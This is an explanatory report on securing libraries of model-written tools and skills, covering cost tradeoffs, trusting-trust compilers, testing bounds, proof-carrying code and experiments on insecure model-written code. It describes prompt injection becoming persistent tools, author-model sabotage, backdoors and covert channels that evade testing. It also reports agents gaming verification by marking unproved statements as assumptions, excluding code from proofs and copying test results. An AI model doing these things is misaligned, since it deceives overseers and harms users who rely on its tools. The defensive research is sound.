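# Securing libraries of model-written tools against backdoors and silent corruption

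## How a library of model-written tools works and where it can fail

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write programs. Having a model write a new program each time the same task comes up wastes money, so developers save the program and let models call it again. A *tool* is a saved piece of code that a model can call to do a task. The *author model* writes the tool, and the *executor model* later selects and runs it. The author model is usually more capable and more expensive. A *tool library* is a lasting store of tools for an agent, which is a model that works through a task in steps, running commands and reading the results. The agent retrieves tools from the library and may add its own.

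Programmers have shared code through libraries for decades, and much of what can go wrong is familiar. But models may now write, test, pick and run a tool without any person reading the code. A fault then reaches every later task that calls the tool, and the model that runs the tool may be worse at spotting the fault than the model that wrote the tool.

### One model writes, another runs

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2024) set out this division of labour in *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*. At the time, GPT-4 was the strong model, GPT-3.5 Turbo was the cheap one, and a call to GPT-4 cost over fifteen times as much. The author model was given three worked examples of a task, such as finding a meeting time that suits everyone, and wrote a Python function to solve them. It then wrote tests from three further examples and ran them. If the function passed, the author model bundled it with demonstrations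 of how to turn a plain-English question into a call to the function. The executor model received the bundle and only had to translate each new question into a call.

This worked very well on the chosen tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 18.9% of 240 new meeting-scheduling problems when it reasoned on its own and all of them when it used GPT-4's function. On a puzzle about tracking shuffled objects, its score rose from 61.6% to 99.6%.

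The testing stage mainly produced the demonstrations. The author model could repair the calls in its tests but not the function itself, and error messages led it to correct a mistake in only two of 60 trials. When GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the functions instead, it failed every time on the harder tasks, mainly because its functions weren't general enough and might work only on the training examples. A sound function could also return a wrong answer if the executor model changed the input. On a bracket-matching task, GPT-4 as executor sometimes closed a few brackets itself before passing the text to the function. Cai and colleagues acknowledged that they had not addressed safety and control in depth.

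By 2026 the saved object is often a *skill*: a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task calls for it. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes one format, a folder whose main file gives a name, a short description and then the instructions, with scripts and reference files alongside. Anthropic, which develops Claude, made the format an open standard in December 2025. Anyone may publish skills or software packages in a *registry*, a public library, so the writer and the user may be strangers.

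Agents can also write skills. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, a guide to connecting agents to outside systems through code, describes agents that save working programs as functions and add an instruction file, building up a toolbox over time. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent*, an open-source agent, creates skills on its own and revises them during use. Research on such changing libraries is very new. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveys 124 papers, 103 of which date from 2026.

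### The price of a rare fault

Tool libraries are appealing mostly because they can save money. In *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026), the open model GLM 5.1 scored 91.1 with a relevant skill at about $0.89 per task, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.7 at $3.26.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a tool costs $2 to write and $0.002 per run, while the strong model working without it costs $0.05 per run. Each run of the tool saves $0.048, so the tool recovers the cost of writing it on the 42nd run (2 / 0.048 ≈ 41.7).

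Now suppose the tool is wrong in 0.5% of cases and that nothing flags the error. This is *silent corruption*: wrong results or altered data that raise no error and look normal. In 10,000 runs it produces 50 wrong results. Over those runs the tool costs $22 against $500 for the strong model, a saving of $478, or $9.56 for each wrong result. If the average wrong result does more damage than that, the library loses money. (This assumes the strong model would make no errors of its own, which is generous to it.)

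Having the strong model redo every run as a check costs $0.05 per run, which is more than the $0.048 the tool saves, so checking has to happen before release or on a sample of runs. Checking before release is affordable but takes many cases. At an error rate of 0.5%, a tester needs about 600 random cases for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. If the strong model supplies the reference answers, those tests cost about $31 and raise the break-even point from 42 runs to about 690. Three tests, the number used in the 2024 experiments, would miss the fault more than 98% of the time.

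Real prices follow a similar pattern. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2026), Claude wrote skills for a simulated two-armed robot, at $4.29 to $8.22 for each skill that passed its final exam. A cheap DeepSeek model then ran three of them for $0.00028 to $0.00054 per episode and succeeded in 147 of 150 episodes. Including the attempts that never produced a usable skill, each finished skill cost $55. Agents are also poor judges of when a tool is worth building. *AllocBench* (2026), which tests this decision, found that leading models can plan a tool-building budget in the abstract but fail to follow it when they have to create tools.

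### Create, store, retrieve, run, revise

A tool goes through a cycle of five steps, and a different party does the checking at each. Li divides the cycle into eight stages, but five are enough to show where a fault like the one in the example could go undetected.

The weakest way to test a model-written tool is to leave the testing to the model that wrote it. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter arrangement at Amazon, where an agent diagnoses alarms on warehouse loading docks by following a written procedure with 44 decision points. Each decision point gets its own tool. Experts specified the logic that labels the test cases, and each tool has 100 to 200 cases for development and a similar number held back. The model that writes the tools has up to three rounds to repair whatever fails. In the library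 that Amazon put into production, 42 of the 44 tools passed every held-back case. Across repeated runs of the procedure, the tools that usually failed missed one to three cases out of roughly 200, which the team considered good enough to deploy. One miss in 200 is 0.5%, the same rate as in the example, but measured on a test set rather than in live traffic.

Held-back tests help only if the author model can't see them. In an early version of their setup, Bai and colleagues audited 58 attempts and found five in which the author model had read and copied code, notes or scores from other attempts on the same machine. They then isolated the author model and drew the 100 exam scenes only after freezing the skill. Any skill that dropped an object or strayed outside the work area even once failed the exam. A skill that has such an accident in 3% of episodes would still pass about one time in twenty.

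Before a tool is stored, someone or something must decide whether to admit it to the library. Li treats this admission gate as the most important boundary in the cycle because agents can generate plausible skills far faster than anyone can establish that they work. At Amazon, a corrected tool goes live only after it passes the held-back cases and a manual review. Bai and colleagues record a cryptographic fingerprint of each file and check it before every episode. A matching fingerprint shows that the file is the one that was tested, but adds no evidence beyond the test results. For skills from elsewhere, the decision falls to whoever installs them. Anthropic recommends installing only from trusted sources and reading the bundled files of anything less trusted.

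Agents retrieve tools by their descriptions. An agent using Anthropic's format at first sees only the name and description of each installed skill. For libraries of thousands, *Toollery* (2026) uses a search step to find a few candidates and then shows the model compact specifications of them, so the amount the model has to read stays constant as the library grows. In the robot experiments, the executor model never saw the code. It therefore checks whether the description fits the task, but nobody at this step checks that the code does what the description says. A separate problem is that the model can pick the wrong tool. In Cai and colleagues' work, the model that matched requests to tools chose correctly about 95% of the time with tools for only six tasks, and Li reports that simple search often starts to degrade somewhere between tens and hundreds of skills.

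If one of Amazon's tools raises an error during a run, software catches it and the agent goes back to writing its own code for that decision. A wrong answer in the right format doesn't trigger this fallback. The executor model is also unlikely to notice anything odd in the code, since an agent can run a skill's script without reading it. But tools can also reduce errors. With them, the error rate of one of Amazon's agents fell from 1.7% to 0.8%, because models improvising code for each alarm had sometimes picked the wrong metric or misreported a correct finding. A saved tool does the same thing every time, so any fault also recurs whenever the same input does.

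Revision can catch faults that earlier steps missed. Amazon logs the version, inputs and outputs of every call, and a monitoring agent reads the logs in batches. The agent detected that a data source had silently switched from percentages to decimals, so that 75 became 0.75, which changed the meaning of the tool's answers even though the tool itself had not changed. A switch like that affects every value at once, whereas a fault in one case out of 200 would barely alter the overall pattern. Kujanpää and colleagues keep human reviewers because they cannot yet guarantee that the system would catch every failure without them.

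Revision can also damage a tool. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Chen (2026) had models rewrite expert-written skills for thirty rounds with no task, run or judgment to guide them. Scores on the SkillsBench benchmark fell by 15 points on average, and the skills first lost the knowledge that the models would not have written down themselves. In the robot experiments, author models that could try out each revision on practice scenes rarely ended up below their starting point. The tasks differ too much for a clean comparison, but testing between rounds is the obvious candidate to explain the difference. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* offers such tests for skills, including blind comparisons of old and new versions. Anthropic built them after noticing that most skill writers are experts in their own subject, not engineers, and had no way to tell whether an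 edit had helped.

### Who causes the harm, and what form it takes

Everything so far assumes an honest author model, one that tries to do the job and sometimes fails. An outsider can also cause harm, either by publishing a harmful skill in a registry or by steering an honest author model into writing one. Outsiders usually steer a model through *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in content that the model reads and then follows as if they came from its user. In an ordinary agent, the effect may end with the session. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that builds its own tools can turn the injected instructions into a tool that outlasts the session and has no external audit trail. Finally, the author model itself might commit *sabotage*, meaning deliberate harm to the work it was asked to do.

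The harm can take several forms, whichever of these parties causes it. A *latent bug* is an unintended fault that stays unnoticed until some input or setting exposes it. Some of Amazon's tools had latent bugs that made them fail on negative denominators and missing values, which neither the written procedure nor the training cases covered. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition chosen by whoever planted it. A *covert channel* passes information through something not meant to carry it, such as routine-looking output that carries information from inside a company to someone outside.

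It is useful to separate a flaw's source from its form because a reviewer sees only the code, which may not reveal the source. A saboteur has good reason to disguise a flaw as an honest mistake, and a prompt injection can lead an honest author model to write a backdoor. The form matters most for testing. Six hundred random test cases will probably expose a bug that occurs once in 200 runs, but no number of cases will expose a backdoor if none of them meets its trigger condition. A covert channel may leave every result correct, and tests of correctness would then miss it.

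Three long-standing protections from ordinary software practice remain. *Provenance*, a checkable record of who or what produced a piece of software, from which inputs and by which steps, lets the owner of a library trace a bad tool to its origin and remove everything else that came from there. In review, a person, another model or a scanning program checks the code before anyone relies on it, and catches the problems that reviewer knows how to recognise. A *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and commands a program can reach, keeps a harmful tool from spreading its damage, but doesn't stop it from putting a wrong number in a report it has permission to write.

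## What theory says about trusting code from another author

Someone who wants to use a tool from an unknown author can read its code, test it, or demand a proof that it works correctly. Computer scientists worked out the limits of all three before models wrote code. Most of their results also apply to model-written code, because they don't depend on who wrote the program.

### Reading the source code

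Programmers write *source code*, which people can read. A program called a compiler translates it into the *executable* that the machine runs. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) showed that harmless source code can produce a harmful program if someone has tampered with the compiler.

Ken Thompson's argument starts from the fact that a program can print an exact copy of itself, along with anything else it carries. He then notes that programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so each version builds the next and can pass on information that no longer appears in the source. His harmless example is a symbol for the vertical tab. A programmer has to state once in the compiler's source that the symbol stands for character 11. After that, the source can use the symbol instead, and the number remains only in the compiler's executable.

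Tampering can survive in a compiled program even when its source code is clean. Thompson altered a C compiler so that the Unix login program it built would accept a password he knew. He also made the compiler insert the code for this backdoor, and the code that did the inserting, into any new compiler it built. He could then delete all of it from the source. Anyone who read the source of either program would find nothing wrong, and rebuilding them with the altered compiler would put the tampering back. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that the same trick would work in any program that handles other programs.

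A language model that writes tools is such a program. Its output is normally source code, which a reviewer can read, but nobody can read the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, as they could read a compiler's source. The request sent to the model also reveals little about the tool it returns. Thompson's original problem remains in whatever compiles or runs the tool, and models have begun to write that software too. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (De Moura, 2026) notes that Anthropic used parallel agents to build a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000, and that no one was formally verifying the result.

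### Building the compiler twice

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a reply to Thompson from an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in 1998. It works as follows:

1. Collect the suspect compiler's executable, its claimed source, and the claimed source of its parent, the compiler that built it (often an earlier version).
2. Repeat the original build and check that the same executable comes out. A corrupted compiler can pass this check, but a failure shows that the tester doesn't control all the inputs.
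3. Compile the parent's source with a trusted compiler of different origin.
4. Use the compiler that results to compile the suspect's source.
5. Compare the outcome, bit for bit, with the suspect executable.

The compiler from step 3 will not match the original parent bit for bit, because a different compiler built it. But both come from the same source, so they should produce identical output in step 4. To escape detection, an attacker would have to corrupt the trusted compiler as well. Wheeler proved that the method works under its assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small, deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

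The test relies on several assumptions. The tester needs good reason to believe that nothing in the trusted compiler, the machine or the comparison program would affect the result. The trusted compiler must interpret the parent's source as its authors intended, and the parent must be deterministic, giving the same output for the same inputs. Even if these assumptions hold, a match shows only that the executable corresponds to its source, so someone still has to read the source for malicious code.

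Little of this carries over when the builder is a language model. The closest thing to source code is the request, but a request in English has no exact meaning that two builders must share. Two uncompromised models will write different programs for the same request, and one model may write different programs on two occasions, so a mismatch is not evidence of tampering. Step 3 has no good equivalent either. Retraining the suspect model with independent software and data handling would be enormously expensive, and the new model might still behave differently.

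A library owner could instead ask several models to write the same tool and compare the tools' outputs on the same inputs, an approach called N-version programming. Wheeler explains that this approach has weaker support than his double-compiling method, because John Knight and Nancy Leveson found in an experiment that separately written programs tended to fail on the same inputs. Double-compiling still works for checking the ordinary compiler used to build a model-written tool.

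### Why no detector can be perfect

If comparing builds doesn't work, the owner can't replace it with a program that correctly reports, for every tool, whether that tool will ever do harm. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no such program can exist. His theorem covers every question about a program's behaviour whose answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

No program can perfectly detect which programs delete files. Suppose a program runs a pure calculation and then deletes a file. It deletes the file exactly when the calculation finishes, so a perfect detector could determine whether any calculation finishes. Alan Turing showed that no program can do that for every calculation.

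Rice's theorem rules out a detector for harmful code that gives a correct yes-or-no answer for every possible program. A library owner can still use a checker that sometimes answers "don't know", and reject the tools it can't decide on. In a language where only certain commands can reach the network, for example, a checker can refuse every tool that contains one of them. It will refuse some harmless tools, but an author model can rewrite those with little effort. A scanner that searches for known bad patterns makes the opposite mistake and lets through harmful tools that match none of them. A sandbox doesn't need to predict what a program will do, because it blocks forbidden actions when the program attempts them.

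### What clean tests establish

Testing can quantify the remaining risk. A tool that fails on a fraction p of inputs passes all of n independent random tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If it passes them all, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability drops to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

| Tests, all passed | Highest failure rate not excluded | Wrong results in 10,000 runs at that rate |
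|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 6,300 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

(The approximation is poor for very small n, so the first two rows use the exact formula.)

Even if the 100 to 200 held-back cases for each of Amazon's tools were a random sample of real alarms, a perfect score could not rule out a failure rate of 1.5% to 3%. The tools may well fail much less often, but the tests alone can't establish that.

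The 95% also applies only to a single tool tested once. Of 1,000 tools that each fail in 1% of cases, about 49 would pass all 300 tests. An author model that can keep submitting new versions with that error rate, with fresh tests each time, has a 63% chance of getting one through within 20 attempts. Reusing the same tests is worse, because the author model can fit the tool to them.

A backdoor defeats the bound because the bound assumes that test inputs resemble live ones. If one random input in a billion triggers the backdoor, the chance that any of 300 random tests triggers it is about 3 in 10 million. The bound still holds for random inputs, but whoever planted the backdoor can choose when to trigger it in live use.

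Honest mistakes can also make code fail only in some cases. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote under Philipp's supervision. One encryption routine was correct at the scheme's smallest setting, where it passed the standard tests, but wrong at larger settings. Only tests at those larger settings exposed the mistake.

### Making the author supply a proof

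*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) proposed a way to run code without trusting its author. The user of the code publishes a safety policy, a formal set of rules about what a program may do and what must be true when it starts and finishes. The author compiles the program and attaches a proof that it obeys the policy (certification). The user's computer checks the proof (validation), and the program can then run any number of times without further checks (execution).

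A formula called the verification condition links the code to its proof. A mechanical procedure computes it from the program and the policy, and if the formula is provable, the program is safe. The author and the user each compute it, so the author can't substitute an easier one. If someone alters the code or the proof on its way to the user, either validation fails or the altered program still obeys the policy.

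Necula's proof-carrying code gets around Rice's theorem by requiring the code's author to prove that the program meets a safety policy. Finding the proof may take great ingenuity, but checking it is routine, and the user rejects any program that arrives without a valid one. The user has to trust only the checker and the policy. This suits tool libraries, since an author model can use a lot of compute to find the proof once, and a checker can then confirm it with very little.

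The policy is the weak point. One of Necula's examples was a hand-optimised function that adds up the numbers in a list. The policy required only that the function read memory where allowed and return an integer, so a function that always returned zero would have satisfied the policy. To rule that out, someone has to write a fuller *specification*, a formal statement of what the result should be.

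### What models can now prove

For decades the main obstacle to verifying code was labour. The engineers who verified seL4, an operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) cites that figure and describes several models proving comparably strong properties of part of a decompression program in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription.

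The benchmark results depend heavily on the language and the size of the task. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave off-the-shelf models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, where an automatic solver does much of the proving, but on only 27% in Lean, where they had to construct more of the proof themselves. Specialised search has since improved on general models in Lean. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) solved 62.3% of a set of 77 tasks, while the published score for Gemini-3-Flash on the same tasks was 7.8%.

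Whole projects are harder. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave agents 90 minutes to write both the code and the proofs for each of 43 software repositories. The best agent, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting, met 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 repositories. Ten of the 43 were not completed by any agent. The missing proofs mostly concerned properties that depend on many parts of a program at once. Many saved tools are single functions, so they are closer to the easier benchmarks.

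With more time and human direction, agents can do much more. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used them to verify xv6, a teaching operating system whose kernel has 6,657 lines of code. The work took 102 days, found 11 bugs, and produced about 1.6 million lines of proof, or about 240 per line of code. A proof checker verifies the proof, so nobody has to read it. The two researchers still had to design much of the structure, and their prompts were about three times as long as their paper.

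The kernel proof also offers another answer to Thompson. Its theorem is about the compiled bytes, so it doesn't require trust in the compiler. If a corrupted compiler had broken a property that the theorem covers, the proof would have failed. Anyone relying on the proof must still trust the proof checker and the model of the hardware. The theorem doesn't cover whether one running program can leak data to another, which is part of what Butler Lampson called the confinement problem in 1973.

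### A correct proof of the wrong thing

A program can pass verification even if nobody has specified what it should do. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced a published method with Claude Opus 4.7 on a standard set of small programming problems. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no statement of what the result should be. For these, the verifier had mostly confirmed basics, such as that the program would finish. The statements were most likely missing because the model copied the worked example in its prompt, which had none either.

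Requiring a specification helps, but the specification may be incomplete. Every program in Vempaty and colleagues' system has to refer to one, yet 11.5% of fully verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. Faults in the tests or in translation between languages could account for some of these failures. The cause is clearer in Philipp's project, where an agent swapped two of the fields used to make encryption keys. The software still passed all its proofs because nobody had specified the order of the fields. The mistake surfaced when the first encrypted message failed against OpenSSH, an independent program.

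Agents also cheat. When one of Philipp's agents couldn't prove certain statements, it marked them as assumptions and reported success. After he forbade this, the agent excluded parts of the code from the proof instead. In Ye and colleagues' benchmark, graders rejected the best agent's work for cheating on 14% of the specifications it failed to meet.

Philipp's later system, described in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026), is designed to address this problem. Humans review the specifications but none of the code or proofs, and the system then blocks the agents that write the code from editing those specifications. When Philipp planted defects to test the system, its verified checkers stopped every attack, but the tools that enforce the process let attacks through in six places, which he then fixed. He also found defects in three existing proof checkers and five solvers that could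 make a false result look proved. He acknowledges that the system can lock in a wrong specification.

Flaws in the checking software are a smaller worry than flaws in specifications, but they occur. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that let Lean display a nonsensical proof as checked. Lean's compiled code for one text operation did not match the operation's logical definition, and the proof used an option that requires the user to trust the compiler. The small core that checks proofs was sound, Lean's list of the proof's assumptions showed the use of that option, and Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days. Slides from Lean (2026) list several independent versions of that core, written in different programming languages. Wheeler's idea of a second, unrelated program is useful here because a proof is either valid or not,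 so if two checkers give different results, at least one is faulty.

An experiment in April 2026 shows that a proof can be effective within its limits. kirandocodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip, a compression library that agents had written and verified, with 105 million automatically generated inputs. The search found no memory faults in the verified code, but it found one in the software that runs Lean programs and a way to crash an unverified part of the library.

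### Which questions remain open

Proof moves human work from reading code to writing specifications, which suits some tools much better than others. A function that sorts records has a specification that a reviewer can read in a minute, but a skill that tells an agent how to write a good market summary has none that a machine could check. Amazon's tools fall in between. A proof could cover every input within the logic the experts specified, but not the cases the written procedure left out, such as negative denominators. Writing the rules formally would probably have forced someone to decide how to handle those cases, though a careless specification could have left them out again.

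If the library's owner writes the specification and a sound checker accepts a proof that the code meets it, the code has the specified properties whether or not its author was honest. Passing tests can't give the same assurance, however many there are, if the author can hide the condition that triggers a backdoor from the tester. Mathematics can't determine how often author models make mistakes or plant backdoors, or how many of these a reviewer would catch, so experiments have to measure them.

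## Experiments on honest mistakes in model-written tools

### Reusing a tool in a riskier setting

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an agent writes a tool for one job and keeps it for the next. They wrote 25 pairs of tasks, each built around a different type of security weakness. The first task was harmless, such as unpacking an archive into a given folder, and the agent could write and save a tool for it. The second task was similar but riskier, since the new archive might, for instance, come from an attacker and write files outside the folder. Nobody asked the agent to write an unsafe tool, so the flaws were honest mistakes.

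Eight models worked through all 25 pairs. On average, 65.5% of their runs on the second task were unsafe.

| Model | Unsafe runs | Fault in the tool | Safe tool, used unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 24% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 32% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 36% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68% | 28% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 32% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 28% | 40% |
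| Qwen3-235B | 68% | 48% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 48% | 28% |

(The paper's introduction gives "over 76%" as a general figure, but in the results only GPT-4o reaches 76%.)

The last two columns matter most to the owner of a tool library. On average, the tool was at fault in 34.5% of runs. In another 31%, the tool was sound, but the agent left out a safety check when using it. Perfect inspection of every new tool would therefore have prevented only about half of the unsafe runs. Shao and colleagues suggest that a model should check a tool again whenever an agent reuses it in a new setting, but they did not test this.

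In one of five more realistic cases, a tool became unsafe without changing. An agent wrote a tool that removed a fixed list of personal details, such as names and phone numbers, from customer records. A second request concerned medical records, stressed a tight deadline and asked the agent to use what it already had. The agent applied the same tool and left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

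These percentages are rough. The best model had 14 unsafe runs and the worst had 19, a gap that chance could easily produce. The researchers also chose tasks where a security mistake was possible, so 65.5% is not an estimate for tools in general. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged all the runs, including its own, and had the lowest unsafe rate. Human experts regraded the runs of GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B and mostly agreed with its grades (Cohen's kappa of 0.72 and 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This suggests that Gemini's grading was reliable in general, but doesn't show whether it graded its own runs leniently.

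### Turning other people's code into tools

An honest agent can also bring in harmful code that someone else wrote. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular open-source projects, producing 371 tampered samples, and asked six models to turn each one into a tool. The models rarely refused. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each refused one sample (0.27%), and Qwen3-235B refused the most, at 27 (7.28%).

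The researchers then told the models to assess each project's safety and refuse unsafe ones. Refusals rose to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B and 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though Qwen2.5-72B improved noticeably less. The two stronger models could evidently detect much of the malicious code but hadn't checked for it until told to. They still accepted nearly a third of the samples. The test included only tampered projects, so it doesn't measure how many harmless ones the models would have refused under the same instruction.

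### Security flaws in newer models' code

The models in those experiments are all more than a year old, and newer ones are far better programmers, but the newer ones still often write insecure code when nobody mentions security. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for six models on 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. Each specification described only what the code should do. The researchers ran hidden tests that attacked the finished program, rather than relying on a model as judge.

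GPT-5.6 Sol wrote working code for 89.1% of the tasks, but code that was also secure for only 24.7%. Claude Fable 5 had the best combined score, 25.1%, and Kimi K3 the worst, 16.4%. A developer who accepted any code that passed the functional tests would have accepted a vulnerability most of the time. Models should write secure code more often on ordinary tasks, because every task here comes from a place where programmers had already made a dangerous mistake, and the researchers favoured difficult cases.

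Success rates varied widely with the type of flaw. Across the six models, 34.3% of attempts succeeded on tasks about memory safety, where the protection is usually a check inside the code, but only 0.7% succeeded where the code had to withhold sensitive information. Wu and colleagues explain that models include the checks that belong to good programming but don't work out unstated rules about who may see what. This is a particular problem for saved tools, since the author model may not know who will use the tool later or on what data. Filling in one or a few functions, the task closest to writing a typical tool, had combined scores no higher than rebuilding a large part of a project.

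A one-sentence request for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's combined score from 24.7% to 46.2%, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's only from 18.0% to 19.1%. The request did little to reduce information exposure. Models also differed in which flaws they avoided. For 198 tasks, at least one of the six models produced working, secure code, while the best single model did so for 113. A second model might therefore catch flaws that the author model misses, although the experiment didn't include review.

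Coding agents also introduce vulnerabilities more often when similar code in the project is less secure. For *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (November 2026), Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues built 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. Both versions of a pair had the same task, but similar code elsewhere in the project was more secure in one of them. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the vulnerability in 91% of attempts in the more secure version and 42% in the other. The average gap for five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, was 35.4 percentage points. In a separate set of 96 web programming tasks, where the agent didn't need the neighbouring code, the average gap was 7.8 points.

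A warning not to copy bugs narrowed the gap in the C and C++ projects but didn't close it. When the researchers asked the agents to review their own flawed code, the agents found the vulnerability 69.9% of the time. Many of these mistakes therefore don't come from ignorance, and a separate review step could catch some of them even if the same model writes and reviews the code. The researchers asked only about code they knew to be flawed, so the figure doesn't measure false alarms. Their tests also looked for one known flaw per C or C++ task and would have missed others.

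### Whether a model notices a wrong answer

If a tool returns a wrong answer without an error, the executor model may be the last component that can catch the mistake before it reaches the user. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five models arithmetic problems together with answers from a broken calculator. The models often copied the wrong answer and invented a justification for it. Their accuracy was up to 47 points lower than with no calculator. A short warning that the tool could be wrong helped the weaker models most. When the models reasoned step by step, the warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and GPT-4's from 86% to 89%.

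In an easier version of the experiment, the models only had to accept or reject the calculator's answer. Half the answers were correct, so guessing would score 50%. Without a warning, GPT-4 scored 92%, GPT-3.5 scored 79% and Command-R, another small model, scored 62%. With a warning, the small models also rejected many correct answers. This is discouraging for tool libraries, because executor models tend to be small. Arithmetic is also unusually easy to check, because a model can often estimate the answer itself.

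Noticing a wrong answer is harder in the middle of a long task. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek R1, through 24 multi-step tasks and made one tool call go wrong. The agents treated the failure as a problem in 91.3% of runs when the tool reported an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60%.

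Even 58.8% probably overstates how often the agents noticed wrong values, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of runs where the tool had worked. If they raised false alarms at the same rate when the values were wrong, they recognised only about 44% of the wrong values ((58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8) ≈ 0.44). Across all kinds of failure, versions of the models that reasoned at length before acting noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often than versions that didn't. These figures rely on a model that read each agent's text and decided whether the agent had noticed a problem, and its agreement with a human was only moderately good (a kappa of 0.69).

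An instruction to check every result also made no difference, although Kraishan tried it only on Claude Haiku 4.5, with and without extended reasoning. This seems to conflict with the 2024 calculator experiment, where a short warning worked well. Kraishan suggests that it is easier to judge a single answer on request than to spot an anomaly while following a plan. The wording may matter too, since the calculator warning said the tool could be wrong and Kraishan's instruction did not.

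Checking whether the agent finished its task won't reliably reveal these errors. In Kraishan's experiment, wrong values hardly changed the final state of the simulated systems, because a number that an agent only reads affects what it tells the user, not what it does. In *Outcome Monitors* (2026), corrupted values spread in roughly one in five of the runs where the researchers could trace them, and about two thirds of those runs still passed. An automatic detector caught 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule about structured values, but only 6 of 27 that were inside plausible text. The damage is easier to see when a wrong value leads the agent to take the wrong actions. Kraishan notes that in *When Tools Fail* (2026), a benchmark where agents can recover by switching to another tool, plausible but wrong responses hurt recovery the most.

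*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the ToolUniverse collection, traces silent failures to the whole chain from the agent through the connecting software to the tool. The tool's code may therefore not be at fault, and testing each tool separately would miss some of these failures.

### Skills written by people and by models

A skill consists largely of instructions, so an honest mistake in one may be bad advice rather than faulty code. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much skills help on 87 tasks with automatic pass-or-fail tests, using 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. Skills curated by human experts raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

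Skills that the models wrote for themselves made things worse. On the three combinations where Li and colleagues tried this, the pass rate fell below the level without any skills:

| Model | Curated skills | Model-written skills |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| GPT-5.5 | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

Part of the drop occurred because some agents never found the skills they had written, and others put effort into writing skills when they needed it for the task. In other cases, agents used skills whose confident instructions were wrong. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, so it can't show how often models write bad advice.

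*SoK* (2026), a survey of research on skills, reports a smaller average drop for model-written skills on an earlier version of the benchmark: 1.3 points, from tests on 86 tasks with seven combinations. Both the models and the tasks have changed since then, so the larger drop doesn't show that models have become worse at writing skills. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that only 79 tasks in the current set also appear in an earlier set of 86, and that some of those have changed. The benefit of curated skills stayed almost the same, at 16.2 points then and 16.6 now.

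Even expert-curated skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, typically because they prescribed one elaborate method without indicating when a simpler one would do. The most comprehensive skills added only 0.7 points, while compact ones added 19.0.

The results for small models are mixed. MiniMax M2.7 passed 34.9% of tasks with curated skills, slightly more than the stronger GLM 5.1 without them (32.7%). But GLM 5.1 passed 58.4% with skills, and the weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained only 4.1 points from them. Skills can save money only if the model is capable enough to follow them.

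### Skills written by one model and run by another

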